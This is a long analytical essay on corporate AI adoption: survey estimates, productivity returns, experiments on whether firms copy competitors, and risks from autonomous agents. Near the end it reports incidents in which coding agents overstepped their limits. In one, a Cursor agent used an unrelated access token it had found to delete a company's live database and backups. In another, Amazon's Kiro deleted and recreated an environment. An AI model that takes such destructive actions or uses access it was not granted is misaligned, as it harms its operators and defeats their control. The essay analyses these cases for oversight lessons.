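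A slow start may even be desirable. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of a technology that might cause a disaster. If every sector adopts the technology at once and disaster strikes, many cannot escape the damage. In the model, it is better for a few sectors to adopt first and for others to follow as time passes without a disaster. Adoption should be slower still if the possible damage is large. The model therefore supports early deployment by some firms, because it produces information about the risk, but not by most.

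### How far deployment has gone

The most representative American figures come from the Census Bureau. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from about 117,000 businesses, collected between November 2025 and February 2026. The response rate was roughly 10 per cent. About 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of these, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common.

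Among firms that reported an effect of AI on workers' tasks, 66 per cent said that it only augmented the tasks, according to TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI-related changes to roles and workload*. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. Across all firms, 2 per cent reported that AI had reduced employment. If all of those firms were among the 18 per cent that used AI in a business function, about one in nine users reported a reduction.

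John Haltiwanger, who co-wrote the study, said in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the share of firms cutting jobs was also 2 per cent among large firms, and that the firms making cuts tended to be those that had reorganised most. He also warned that the situation could change quickly. The firms that have reorganised most may therefore be a better guide than the average firm to how autonomous systems will affect jobs.

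In a study funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Yu and colleagues had a language model score 510 large listed American companies on the passages about AI in their annual reports. Scores ran from 1 (no evidence of current use) to 5 (AI at the core of strategy and operations). In 2025, 11 per cent of companies scored 5, and another 10 per cent scored 4, which meant that they used AI in production and expected specific financial results. The combined share had been 5 per cent in 2022. Technology companies made up two-thirds of the top group. No bank scored 5, and 85 per cent of banks scored 3, which meant that they used AI in particular products or processes but did not yet stress its financial effects.

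These scores fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety only loosely. Almost half of utilities showed no current use of AI, but 31 per cent of healthcare equipment and services companies scored 4 or 5, while no food or materials company did. The scores may also be too high, because Ju found that companies under competitive pressure overstate their AI investment in annual reports. Yu and colleagues rely on the law against misleading investors to keep hype out of those reports.

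Neither study isolates autonomous systems. A coding agent that works unattended for an hour can still "augment" a programmer, so the Census figure for augmentation doesn't show that people approve each step. Yotzov and colleagues do report some types of use separately. In the four countries they surveyed, 41 per cent of firms used language models to generate text, 9 per cent used robotics and 3 per cent used autonomous vehicles.

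There is less evidence on agents themselves. TinyFish's *Adoption rate is a dashboard metric* cites a study of 306 practitioners, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which 68 per cent of agents in production ran ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. In January 2025, Gartner polled 3,412 people attending its webinars; 19 per cent said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42 per cent said conservatively (Gartner, 2025). People who attend such webinars probably follow new technology more closely than most.

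### Why surveys disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) is the Federal Reserve comparison that put American adoption at 18, 41 or 78 per cent, depending on the survey. Allen attributes most of the gap to which firms or people each survey counts, and less to how the questions are worded. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but employ only 27 per cent of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 per cent and employ 56 per cent.

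Weighting AI adoption rates by employment can change them substantially. If 60 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, and 15 per cent of all other firms did, the overall share of firms using AI would be 15.4 per cent. Weighted by employment, it would be 40 per cent. Both figures would be correct, but only the second would measure the share of workers employed by firms that use AI.

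Estimates of adoption also depend on how it is defined. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts a firm as an adopter if it has posted at least one job ad that mentions AI. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then broadened the question to any business function. The table compares estimates from late 2025 and early 2026.

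| What the estimate counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a job advertisement that mentions AI | 6% | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% | Yu and colleagues, from Census data |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers using generative AI at work | 41% | Allen |
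| Workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | 78% | Allen |

Haltiwanger found that the Census data also give rates of 50 to 70 per cent for larger firms in the sectors that use AI most, close to the rates in surveys of executives. The surveys therefore conflict less than they appear to. Some of the remaining difference may come from executives who feel pressure to report that they use AI, as Allen points out, which would inflate the highest estimates.

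### Returns so far

Productivity gains have been small on average. Yotzov and colleagues ran their surveys through the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Executives estimated that AI had raised their firms' productivity by an average of 0.29 per cent over three years. Since 89 per cent reported no effect, the rest must have averaged a gain of about 2.6 per cent. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. Executives in the British and American panels have forecast their own sales and staffing accurately in the past, but they have less experience to draw on when forecasting the effects of a new technology.

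Company accounts contain some signs of a J-curve. Outside the technology sector, Yu and colleagues found that profit margins were about 3 percentage points lower when a company scored 3 for AI use than when it scored 1, and 13 points higher when it scored 5. But very few companies outside technology scored 5, and the dip was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for trends in each sector. Revenue per employee did not differ by level of AI use. They stress that these are correlations, and that profitable companies may be able to afford more AI.

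In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) looked for the same pattern in listed companies' quarterly calls with investors. From data on 13,331 companies around the world, they matched 1,296 that repeatedly described using AI with similar companies that never did. Before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, revenue and revenue per employee each grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched companies. After the release, the gap in revenue growth closed, and adopters' revenue per employee may have grown faster. Their employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly.

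Rice and Guerrini interpret this as the dip followed by the start of the rise. But the later results come partly from companies that adopted after ChatGPT, so they may reflect improvements in AI rather than the benefits of early adopters' patience.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found the opposite effect on jobs. It linked 21,559 American firms' payments to AI vendors with estimates of their staff numbers. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens work for Ramp and Revelio Labs, which supplied the data. Over the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had about 10 per cent more staff than expected from their earlier growth and that of later adopters. Other adopters showed no clear change. Ramp's customers lean towards technology and office work. Firms that expect to grow may also buy more AI for that reason, and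 staff growth does not measure the return on AI spending.

Software development offers the most direct evidence on autonomous systems. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, drawing on Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and releases of finished software by only 30 per cent.

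Demirer and colleagues blame bottlenecks in the work that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up for little of the other. A simple formula with this elasticity is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code, H is human review and Y is finished software. If all three start at 1, doubling the code raises finished software by 21 per cent. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent if nobody does more reviewing. A firm that judged its coding agents by commits would therefore greatly overestimate them.

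Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose in most of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

These modest averages do not prove that firms were wrong to deploy. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of companies' IT infrastructure, who said that 28 per cent of AI projects fully succeeded and 20 per cent failed outright. If each project cost $1 million, each full success earned $5 million and the rest earned nothing, the average project would still gain 0.28 × $5 million − $1 million = $0.4 million. Showing that a deployment was premature would require knowing what the firm would have earned by waiting, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute is a comparison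 with similar firms that adopted later or not at all, and such comparisons have produced mixed results.

### Acting before the results

Staffing decisions have run further ahead of the evidence. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries for the Return on AI Institute, whose research partner, Scaled Agile, sells management training. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that only 2 per cent said their organisation had made large staff cuts because of AI it was already using, while almost 60 per cent had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected future gains. A press release on the survey was headlined *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). That ratio compares hiring freezes with large staff cuts, which are a much bigger step. A freeze is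 also easier to undo, because a firm that stops hiring while it tests an agent keeps the people who can take the work back.

Executives' forecasts about jobs have been less reliable than those about adoption. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), survey respondents reported staff reductions well below what they had expected, but a larger share than in 2025 expected reductions in the coming year.

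Companies that cut staff have not clearly benefited either. In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 80 per cent reported reducing their workforce, but companies making cuts did not earn higher returns on AI (Angelo, 2026). Not all these cuts were due to AI, and S&P Global (2026) concluded from its own research that other causes of recent reductions were in many cases at least as important.

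Companies have also kept spending on AI without clear results. In late 2025, the public relations firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives and other senior executives at large companies. According to TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026*, 68 per cent of chief executives planned to spend more on AI in 2026, though fewer than half of current projects had paid for themselves. Spending more can be a reasonable bet if the successes are large enough, as the example of the IT projects shows.

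Cancelled agent projects are weaker evidence of hasty deployment than they seem. Gartner forecast that more than 40 per cent of agent projects would be cancelled by the end of 2027, but its webinar poll covered investment rather than cancellations. Gartner also described most agent projects at the time as early experiments. Cancelling an experiment after a poor result is not evidence that starting it was a mistake, provided it was small and the firm could still do the work without the agent.

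Most of the deployment in these surveys meets that condition, but the staffing decisions made before results were available do not. A bank that gives an agent 5 per cent of its calls learns something whether the agent succeeds or fails. If it dismisses its call-centre staff before the agent has answered a customer, it gains no information and makes failure more expensive.

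## Whether firms deploy AI because their competitors do

Companies that freeze hiring before an AI agent has been shown to work may be copying one another, or they may all have read the same forecast. Adoption figures can't show which explanation is right. Since 2024, economists have tested this with experiments in three large business surveys. They find that news about competitors changes some firms' plans for AI or robots, but they did not study AI agents separately in any of the experiments.

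### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

Firms that share vendors, customers and labour costs can adopt AI at similar times without copying one another, which can look like strong influence between competitors. Suppose an AI tool is worth buying for 60 per cent of insurers and 20 per cent of builders, and every firm decides alone. An analyst who pooled the two industries would find that firms with many adopters among their competitors were three times as likely to adopt the tool, even though no firm had imitated another. Comparing insurers only with other insurers would help, but if a vendor has sales staff in one city and not another, the same false pattern would appear between cities.

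Competitors can also influence each other. If two banks launch voice bots in the same spring, the launch dates don't show whether the second followed the first or the first hurried because it expected the second to launch.

One remedy is to find something that changed rivals' behaviour without directly affecting the firm, as Ju did with research tax credits in other American states. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) mention a similar study of electronic medical records, which used links between hospitals in the same chain but different local markets. A chain may install a records system everywhere because of conditions in one city, so its competitors in other cities face a new adopter for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances. These studies must assume that the outside change affects the firm only through its rivals, which nobody can fully check. A tax credit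 in one state might, for example, make AI specialists scarcer in the next.

### How randomised information helps

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by changing what firms believe about their competitors. Two of the experiments, one in Italy and one in a group of twelve countries, followed the same steps:

1. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had adopted the technology.
2. A random half of the firms then learned the share recorded in an earlier survey.
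3. Every firm forecast the share of similar firms that would adopt in future.
4. Every firm reported its own plans.

Firms receive the information at random, so the two halves face the same prices, vendors and customers on average. If the informed firms plan to adopt more, the information is the likely reason. This comparison is close to Bikhchandani and Sharma's test of herding.

The researchers can also use the design to estimate how strongly firms respond to their competitors' expected adoption. Suppose two groups of firms both guessed 10 points too low, and only one group learned the true figure. If the informed group's forecast of competitors' adoption ends up 5 points higher than the other group's, and its own planned adoption 3 points higher, then each extra point of expected adoption by competitors raises a firm's own planned adoption by 0.6 points. The researchers average this comparison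 over firms with errors of every size. They have to assume that firms with large errors don't react more strongly for some other reason. That assumption could fail if, say, the firms that guessed worst had never thought about AI, and the survey itself prompted them to start.

### Robots and AI in Italy

Between February and May 2025, Cullen and colleagues ran their experiment in the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the main questions. The researchers divided them into 22 groups by sector and size, and told half the firms what share of their own group used AI or robots.

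Among firms that received no information, 93 per cent underestimated their competitors' adoption by at least 2.5 points, and the average guess was 24.6 points below the survey's figure. That gap is for AI and robotics combined, so it doesn't show how wrong firms were about AI alone.

Learning the true figure raised firms' forecast of their competitors' adoption in 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 per cent. It also affected their own plans, but only for robots.

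| Technology the firm plans to use by 2027 | Uninformed firms | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 points |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points |

The effect on robots is statistically significant, but the effects on predictive and generative AI are not. The share of firms already using predictive AI was also 3.3 points higher among the informed firms, which could explain all of the small positive estimate. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest response. The 90 per cent confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, so the true effect on AI plans could be about as large as the estimated effect on robots.

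Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons why firms might respond less to news about AI. More of them already planned to use it, which left fewer to persuade. AI was also newer, and most of its users were still experimenting, whereas most users of robots used them extensively. Among extensive users of robots, the median firm spent 15.5 per cent of its investment on advanced technologies, compared with 4 per cent among extensive users of AI. A competitor's robots may therefore look like a more serious threat than its AI. A simpler possibility is that manufacturers thought mainly of robots when they received the figure, which combined the two technologies.

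Each increase of 1 percentage point in the share of competitors that a firm expected to adopt robots raised the chance that it planned to adopt them by 0.704 points. If firms' forecasts kept pace with real adoption, an initial rise of 1 point would lead to a further 0.704 points, then about 0.5, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.704), or about 3.4 points. In practice the effect would probably be slower and weaker, because firms don't usually have accurate figures on adoption. Even when the central bank supplied them, the average firm gave them a weight of only 26 per cent, against 74 per cent for its own earlier guess.

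About 95 per cent of firms took the survey in a format that let them go back and correct their first guess after reading the answer, and some apparently did. The researchers therefore measured errors only among firms that had received no information, and used those firms to predict what the others would originally have guessed. Respondents may also have overstated their plans because they thought that was what the researchers wanted, but it is hard to see why they would do so for robots and not for AI.

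### AI investment in twelve countries

A second experiment did find an effect on AI. *Innovation without borders*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, covered 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries in the last quarter of 2025, using a survey that the European Central Bank and the European Commission run mostly by telephone. Informed firms heard two figures for the share of similar firms that had invested in AI by June 2025, one for their own country and one for Germany, France and Italy.

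These firms had also guessed too low, by an average of 14 points for their own country and 7 points for the three large economies. The researchers told half of them the true figures, then asked all of them what percentage of the firm's total investment would go to AI over the next twelve months. The average answer was 10.13 per cent among informed firms and 8.33 per cent among the others. The difference of 1.8 points is statistically significant, and it makes the informed firms' share about a fifth larger.

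The response came from beliefs about domestic firms. Each extra percentage point in the expected share of domestic peers investing in AI raised the share of a firm's own investment going to AI by 0.570 points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.224 points and was not statistically significant. The information raised firms' forecasts by 4.3 points for domestic peers and 3.3 points for foreign ones, so the two estimates imply a change of 4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224, or about 1.7 points, which fits the overall result fairly well.

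Although the effect is large for two sentences heard over the telephone, it does not seem to come merely from hearing a number. If hearing that 28 per cent of similar firms have invested in AI made people give a higher number in answer to the next question, whatever it was, the foreign percentage should have raised answers too. It did not, even though firms used it to revise their forecasts.

The Italian study and this one measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Cullen and colleagues estimated the effect on whether a firm planned to use AI at all, although their survey also asked how extensively it would do so. The twelve-country study looked mainly at how much a firm would spend, and 78 per cent of the uninformed firms already expected to spend something. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether a firm planned any AI investment, their estimate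 was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. News about competitors may therefore lead firms that have already chosen AI to spend more on it, with less effect on whether others start, and a yes-or-no measure would miss most of that increase.

### Adoption a year later in Germany

Firms may not carry out the plans they report. A German experiment checked what firms had done a year later. Menkhoff (2024), in *Firms' AI Adoption*, set out the design, which would divide about 6,000 firms into three roughly equal groups. One group would receive no information, another would read about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and the third would learn how many firms in its own industry used AI.

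Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that the information made firms more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity, but no more certain. Firms whose beliefs had risen were more likely to have adopted AI a year later, but only if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This makes sense, since employees without that authority can't decide to buy an AI system. It also suggests that surveys answered by junior staff will understate how much firms respond to such information.

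The adoption result concerns beliefs about productivity, which both research evidence and news about competitors can raise. It therefore supports the idea that information leads to adoption more directly than the idea that firms follow rivals. The news about competitors also had effects of its own. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, perhaps because they now expected tougher competition from others with lower costs. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business. If they had mainly feared falling behind, learning how many competitors had AI should have made them more pessimistic. They may have taken the news as a sign that AI would soon help them too.

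### Learning from rivals or competing with them

A firm might follow its competitors because their choices suggest that AI works, as in the cascade model, or because it fears losing customers to them. The Italian and twelve-country studies both tried to separate these motives by comparing markets that many firms share with markets that a few dominate. The researchers reasoned that a monopolist can still learn from firms elsewhere but has no rival to lose customers to, so if competition drives firms to follow each other, the effect should be stronger in markets with many firms.

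The table shows how much one extra point of expected adoption by (domestic) competitors raised a firm's own planned figure.

| Type of firm | Italy, chance of using robots | Twelve countries, AI's share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| In less concentrated markets | 0.567 | 0.803 (unreliable) |
| In more concentrated markets | 0.734 | 0.418 |
| Smaller firms | 0.929 | 0.835 (unreliable) |
| Larger firms | 0.358 | 0.430 |

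The Italian study measured size by market share and the twelve-country study by sales. In the cells marked unreliable, the information changed firms' forecasts too weakly for a reliable estimate.

The two studies found opposite patterns by market concentration. Italian firms responded somewhat more in concentrated markets, and Cullen and colleagues infer that learning must play some part. In the twelve countries, firms responded more in less concentrated markets, which Baumann and colleagues take as a sign of competition. The evidence for both patterns is weak, because the Italian differences are not statistically significant and the twelve-country comparison relies on one of the unreliable estimates. The studies also looked at different technologies and measured different things, so both patterns could be real.

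The test is doubtful because concentration is a poor measure of rivalry. Two airlines that share a route may watch each other more closely than a hundred hairdressers in the same city do. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model of preemption, the clearest race is also between two firms. A strong response in a concentrated market is therefore consistent with both fear of a rival and learning.

Small firms responded more than large ones in both studies, which could also be due to either competition or learning from other firms. Baumann and colleagues expect small firms to face stronger competition, but small firms are also less able to run their own trials, so they have more to learn from what others do.

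The weak response to foreign firms is more informative. A Portuguese furniture maker could learn something about AI from German furniture makers, even if none of them sold to its customers. If firms mainly wanted to know whether the technology worked, news from abroad should have had some effect on their plans. Firms that export little, and firms in industries that trade little across borders, also seemed to respond more to domestic peers, although these comparisons also rely on weak estimates. These results favour competition as the explanation. However, German firms have different suppliers, staff and regulations, so the Portuguese firm may reasonably think it can learn little about its own prospects from their experience.

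A cleaner experiment would tell some firms about adopters that closely resemble them but serve different customers, such as dentists in a distant city of the same country. Those firms could learn from the adopters but would have no reason to fear them.

### Firms that underestimate their rivals

Most managers underestimate how many of their competitors use AI, which fits poorly with the view that herding causes premature deployment. If promoters had convinced managers that everybody else already had AI, managers should overestimate that number. And if firms follow their competitors, underestimating it holds adoption back. Both research teams conclude that poor information may cause firms to invest too little, and they suggest that governments tell firms how many of their peers have adopted new technologies.

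Firms may underestimate other firms' AI adoption by less than these studies suggest. The Italian figure counted firms that had said in early 2024 that they planned to adopt AI or robots by the end of that year, and some of those plans may have fallen through. The figures in the twelve-country study came from groups that averaged 56 firms, and one group had only three. The size of the gap also depends on how AI adoption is defined. Cullen and colleagues cite an EU survey in which 13.5 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI. Firms in the twelve countries guessed that about 16 per cent of similar domestic firms had invested in it, which is close to the EU figure and far below the one the researchers gave them. Both research teams acknowledge some measurement error but think it is too small to explain the gaps.

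Even if firms underestimate how many of their competitors use AI, they may not be investing too little in it. The experiments show only that firms would plan to invest more if they knew what others were doing. Whether they should depends on whether the others had good reasons. If many adopters had copied other firms, the adoption rate would make the case for AI look stronger than it is, and a government campaign publicising that rate would spread any mistake the adopters had made. If firms invest more because they fear losing customers to one another, they could all spend more and end up with the same customers as before.

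The percentages also include many firms that do little with AI. In the twelve-country survey, 32 per cent of firms said they used AI very infrequently and only 9 per cent said they used it significantly. A firm told that a third of its competitors have "invested in AI" might imagine much more than an occasional experiment. A campaign that also reported how intensively firms used AI, and what results they got, would give managers a better basis for deciding. Menkhoff's experiment shows that firms respond to evidence about productivity.

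Firms can also underestimate how much their typical competitor uses AI while overestimating how much the leaders do. In all twelve countries, firms believed AI investment was more common in Germany, France and Italy than at home. In fact, the average share of firms investing was slightly lower in those three countries, at 25 per cent, than in the other nine, at 29 per cent. An insurance manager may likewise think most insurers have done little with AI but the famous ones are far ahead. If she copies the famous ones, as Strang and Still's benchmarking teams tended to do, she can herd without believing that most insurers have adopted AI. Neither the Italian nor the twelve-country experiment gave firms information about particular companies, so neither tested this kind of imitation.

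### What executives say about their motives

Executives' explanations for adopting AI don't reveal what their firms would have done if their competitors hadn't adopted it. Some executives do mention competitors, as in the case of the interviewee who described firms asking about "competitor X". But a bank whose pilot went well might still cite a rival to justify the purchase to its board, because the board will grasp that argument faster than a table of test results. A bank that copied its rival might instead tell a survey that it wanted to improve customer service, because that sounds more responsible.

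Answers also depend on the choices a survey offers. The twelve-country survey asked firms that used AI to pick their two main reasons from a list. The most common was improving core processes (28 per cent), followed by improving other processes (25 per cent), supporting research and innovation (14 per cent), cutting staff costs (12 per cent) and expanding the range of products (9 per cent). Keeping up with competitors was not among the reasons reported. Yet in the same survey, the firms planned to spend more on AI after hearing about their peers, an influence that does not appear in their stated reasons.

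An executive's stated fear of falling behind is also not enough to tell which explanation of herding is right. She might mean that a rival will take her customers, that investors will think her company old-fashioned, or that so many competitors can't all be wrong.

### From AI budgets to autonomous systems

The experiments measured plans, investment and adoption, but did not record how freely any AI system could act. A bigger AI budget can make deployment either more or less cautious. A bank that raises AI's share of its investment from 8 to 10 per cent might spend the difference on an agent that issues refunds, or on staff to test and monitor an agent it already has. A bank can also make an agent much more autonomous without investing anything, by letting it issue refunds without an employee's approval. None of these surveys would detect that change. They could also miss the agent itself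 if the bank pays for it by monthly subscription and doesn't count that as investment.

The Italian results for robots may be a better guide to agents than the results for AI in general. An industrial robot, like an agent, works without a person approving each step, although many robots only repeat a fixed routine. Cullen and colleagues think firms respond more to competitors' use of mature technologies, because the decision to use one is a clearer signal. If so, firms may copy their competitors' use of autonomous systems more readily once those competitors use agents for a large part of their work. Herding would then be more common, but deployment would be less likely to be premature because there should be more evidence about agents by that time.

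Researchers could test this with the same method. They could tell a random half of firms what share of their competitors let AI agents act without approval, then record over the following year how long each firm tested its agents and which approvals it removed. Under the design registered in *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the Italian researchers already plan to ask some of the same firms a year later whether they have adopted AI. They could add one question about how many of the AI's actions a person still approves.

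## Whether herding makes deployed systems riskier

Herding raises risk only if it changes how firms deploy their systems, not just whether they buy them. Firms may cut trials short or let agents act before anyone can supervise them properly, or so many firms may rely on the same few models that their systems all fail together.

### Shorter trials

Firms have a reason to test less if they trust their competitors' testing, mainly want approval or fear losing a race. Short trials mostly miss rare faults. Suppose a claims agent makes a serious mistake once in every 5,000 claims, and an insurer tests it on 1,000 claims a week. A ten-week trial has an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one such mistake, compared with 18 per cent for a one-week trial. If the agent then handles 10,000 claims a week, it will make about two serious mistakes every week.

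Even long trials don't find everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that most firms deploying agents can't afford thorough testing. People therefore have to supervise agents during operation, and a short trial is most dangerous where that supervision is weak.

There is little evidence that competition shortens trials. The closest is *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), in which 47 per cent of 202 senior decision-makers at large American public companies said their company had at some point bypassed its AI governance to meet a deployment deadline. But EY, which ran the survey, sells assurance services, and the deadlines may have come from customers or budgets rather than rivals.

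### Permissions before oversight

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that firms relax approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable, and that they check risky or irreversible actions more closely. A firm that removes these requirements because its competitors have done so skips the step of establishing that its own agent is reliable.

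The best independent survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that many firms limit how long their agents act alone. It found that 68 per cent of agents run ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. That figure is based on the 86 of 306 survey responses that concerned systems in production or pilot use. The study also included interviews with 20 teams. Teams often gave agents to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm inside the firm and staff could catch them. Even when an agent served customers, an expert usually checked its output. However, 75 per cent of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in use.

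Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and set out to study successful deployments, so their sample probably underrepresents careless firms. They collected the data between April and November 2025, and firms may have loosened their controls since. A limit of ten steps also doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent can delete a database in one.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 products that firms can buy. All are publicly available, general-purpose agents that can change files or records and make at least three tool calls unaided. The index includes agents from level 2 on the five-level scale of autonomy, where user and agent share the work, so not all are autonomous systems. The researchers used public information and developers' comments, and did not test the agents.

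They found that 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously had no documented way. Twelve agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Agents that businesses build on enterprise platforms often run without human involvement after an event such as a new email triggers them. HubSpot's platform, for example, requires approval by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it.

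The index records only what developers disclose, so it may miss safeguards that aren't publicly documented. It also can't show how buyers configure their agents, which matters because enterprise platforms leave many safeguards for the customer to set up, and a customer in a hurry may skip them.

Surveys by security vendors and the trade press are weaker evidence:

- Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. Policies rarely change that fast, so the two surveys may simply have reached different people.
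- Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, and a count of accidents gives no accident rate unless one knows how many agents were running.

Keeping a person involved may also achieve less than firms expect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either theoretical or based on artificial tasks, so firms have little evidence of how many mistakes their reviewers will catch.

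### Two coding agents and a driverless car

Individual accidents can show which checks were missing, and sometimes whether competition was the reason.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

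The agent did not have permission to delete volumes, but it found an access token in an unrelated file. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who said the company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete live data. Railway had not warned the company about this. The system therefore lacked a limit on the token's powers and a barrier between the deletion command and the backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blames an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". Crane was a customer harmed by the incident, and his accusation against vendors does not show that PocketOS adopted the agent because its competitors had.

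Amazon had a similar accident in December 2025, when its coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated an environment it was working on, interrupting a cloud service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. Gizmodo reports that Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The distinction is not very reassuring, since access controls are one of the main ways to limit what an autonomous agent can do.

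There are signs of pressure to adopt AI tools at Amazon, but no proof that it caused the accident. The company wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). A news story carried by LexisNexis describes Amazon as fighting a reputation for trailing its rivals in AI tools. Neither source shows that engineers gave Kiro too much access because of this pressure.

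An internal Amazon document about later failures on its shopping site is closer to an admission of haste. It mentions new uses of generative AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established", as quoted in *A ‘high blast radius’* (Sawers, 2026). But Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki (Fortune, 2026), so on that account the agent took no harmful action itself.

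An older accident received a full public investigation. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee at the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

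The board blamed her inattention and Uber's poor safety culture, not competition. Anthony Levandowski, who once led Uber's self-driving work, saw it as a race Uber had to win, according to messages that came out in a lawsuit by Uber's rival Waymo. But Uber had fired him the year before the crash, and the messages do not explain why it removed the second employee.

In all three cases, a system could take actions that no one was effectively supervising. None of the cases shows that a competitor's progress caused this.

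### When many firms use the same model

Firms can also create a risk together that none of them creates alone. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that this can make decisions worse on average, even under normal conditions and even when the algorithm is better than what each firm used before.

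In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm either makes its own ranking or buys one from a vendor, which sells the same ranking to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. A firm's own ranking puts the excellent candidate first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm's does so 70 per cent of the time. When either ranking is wrong, it is equally likely to put her second or last. The table shows the chance that she is hired.

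| | By a firm using the algorithm | By a firm using its own ranking | By either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither buys the algorithm** | – | 44% | 88% |
| **One buys it** | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| **Both buy it** | 42.5% | – | 85% |

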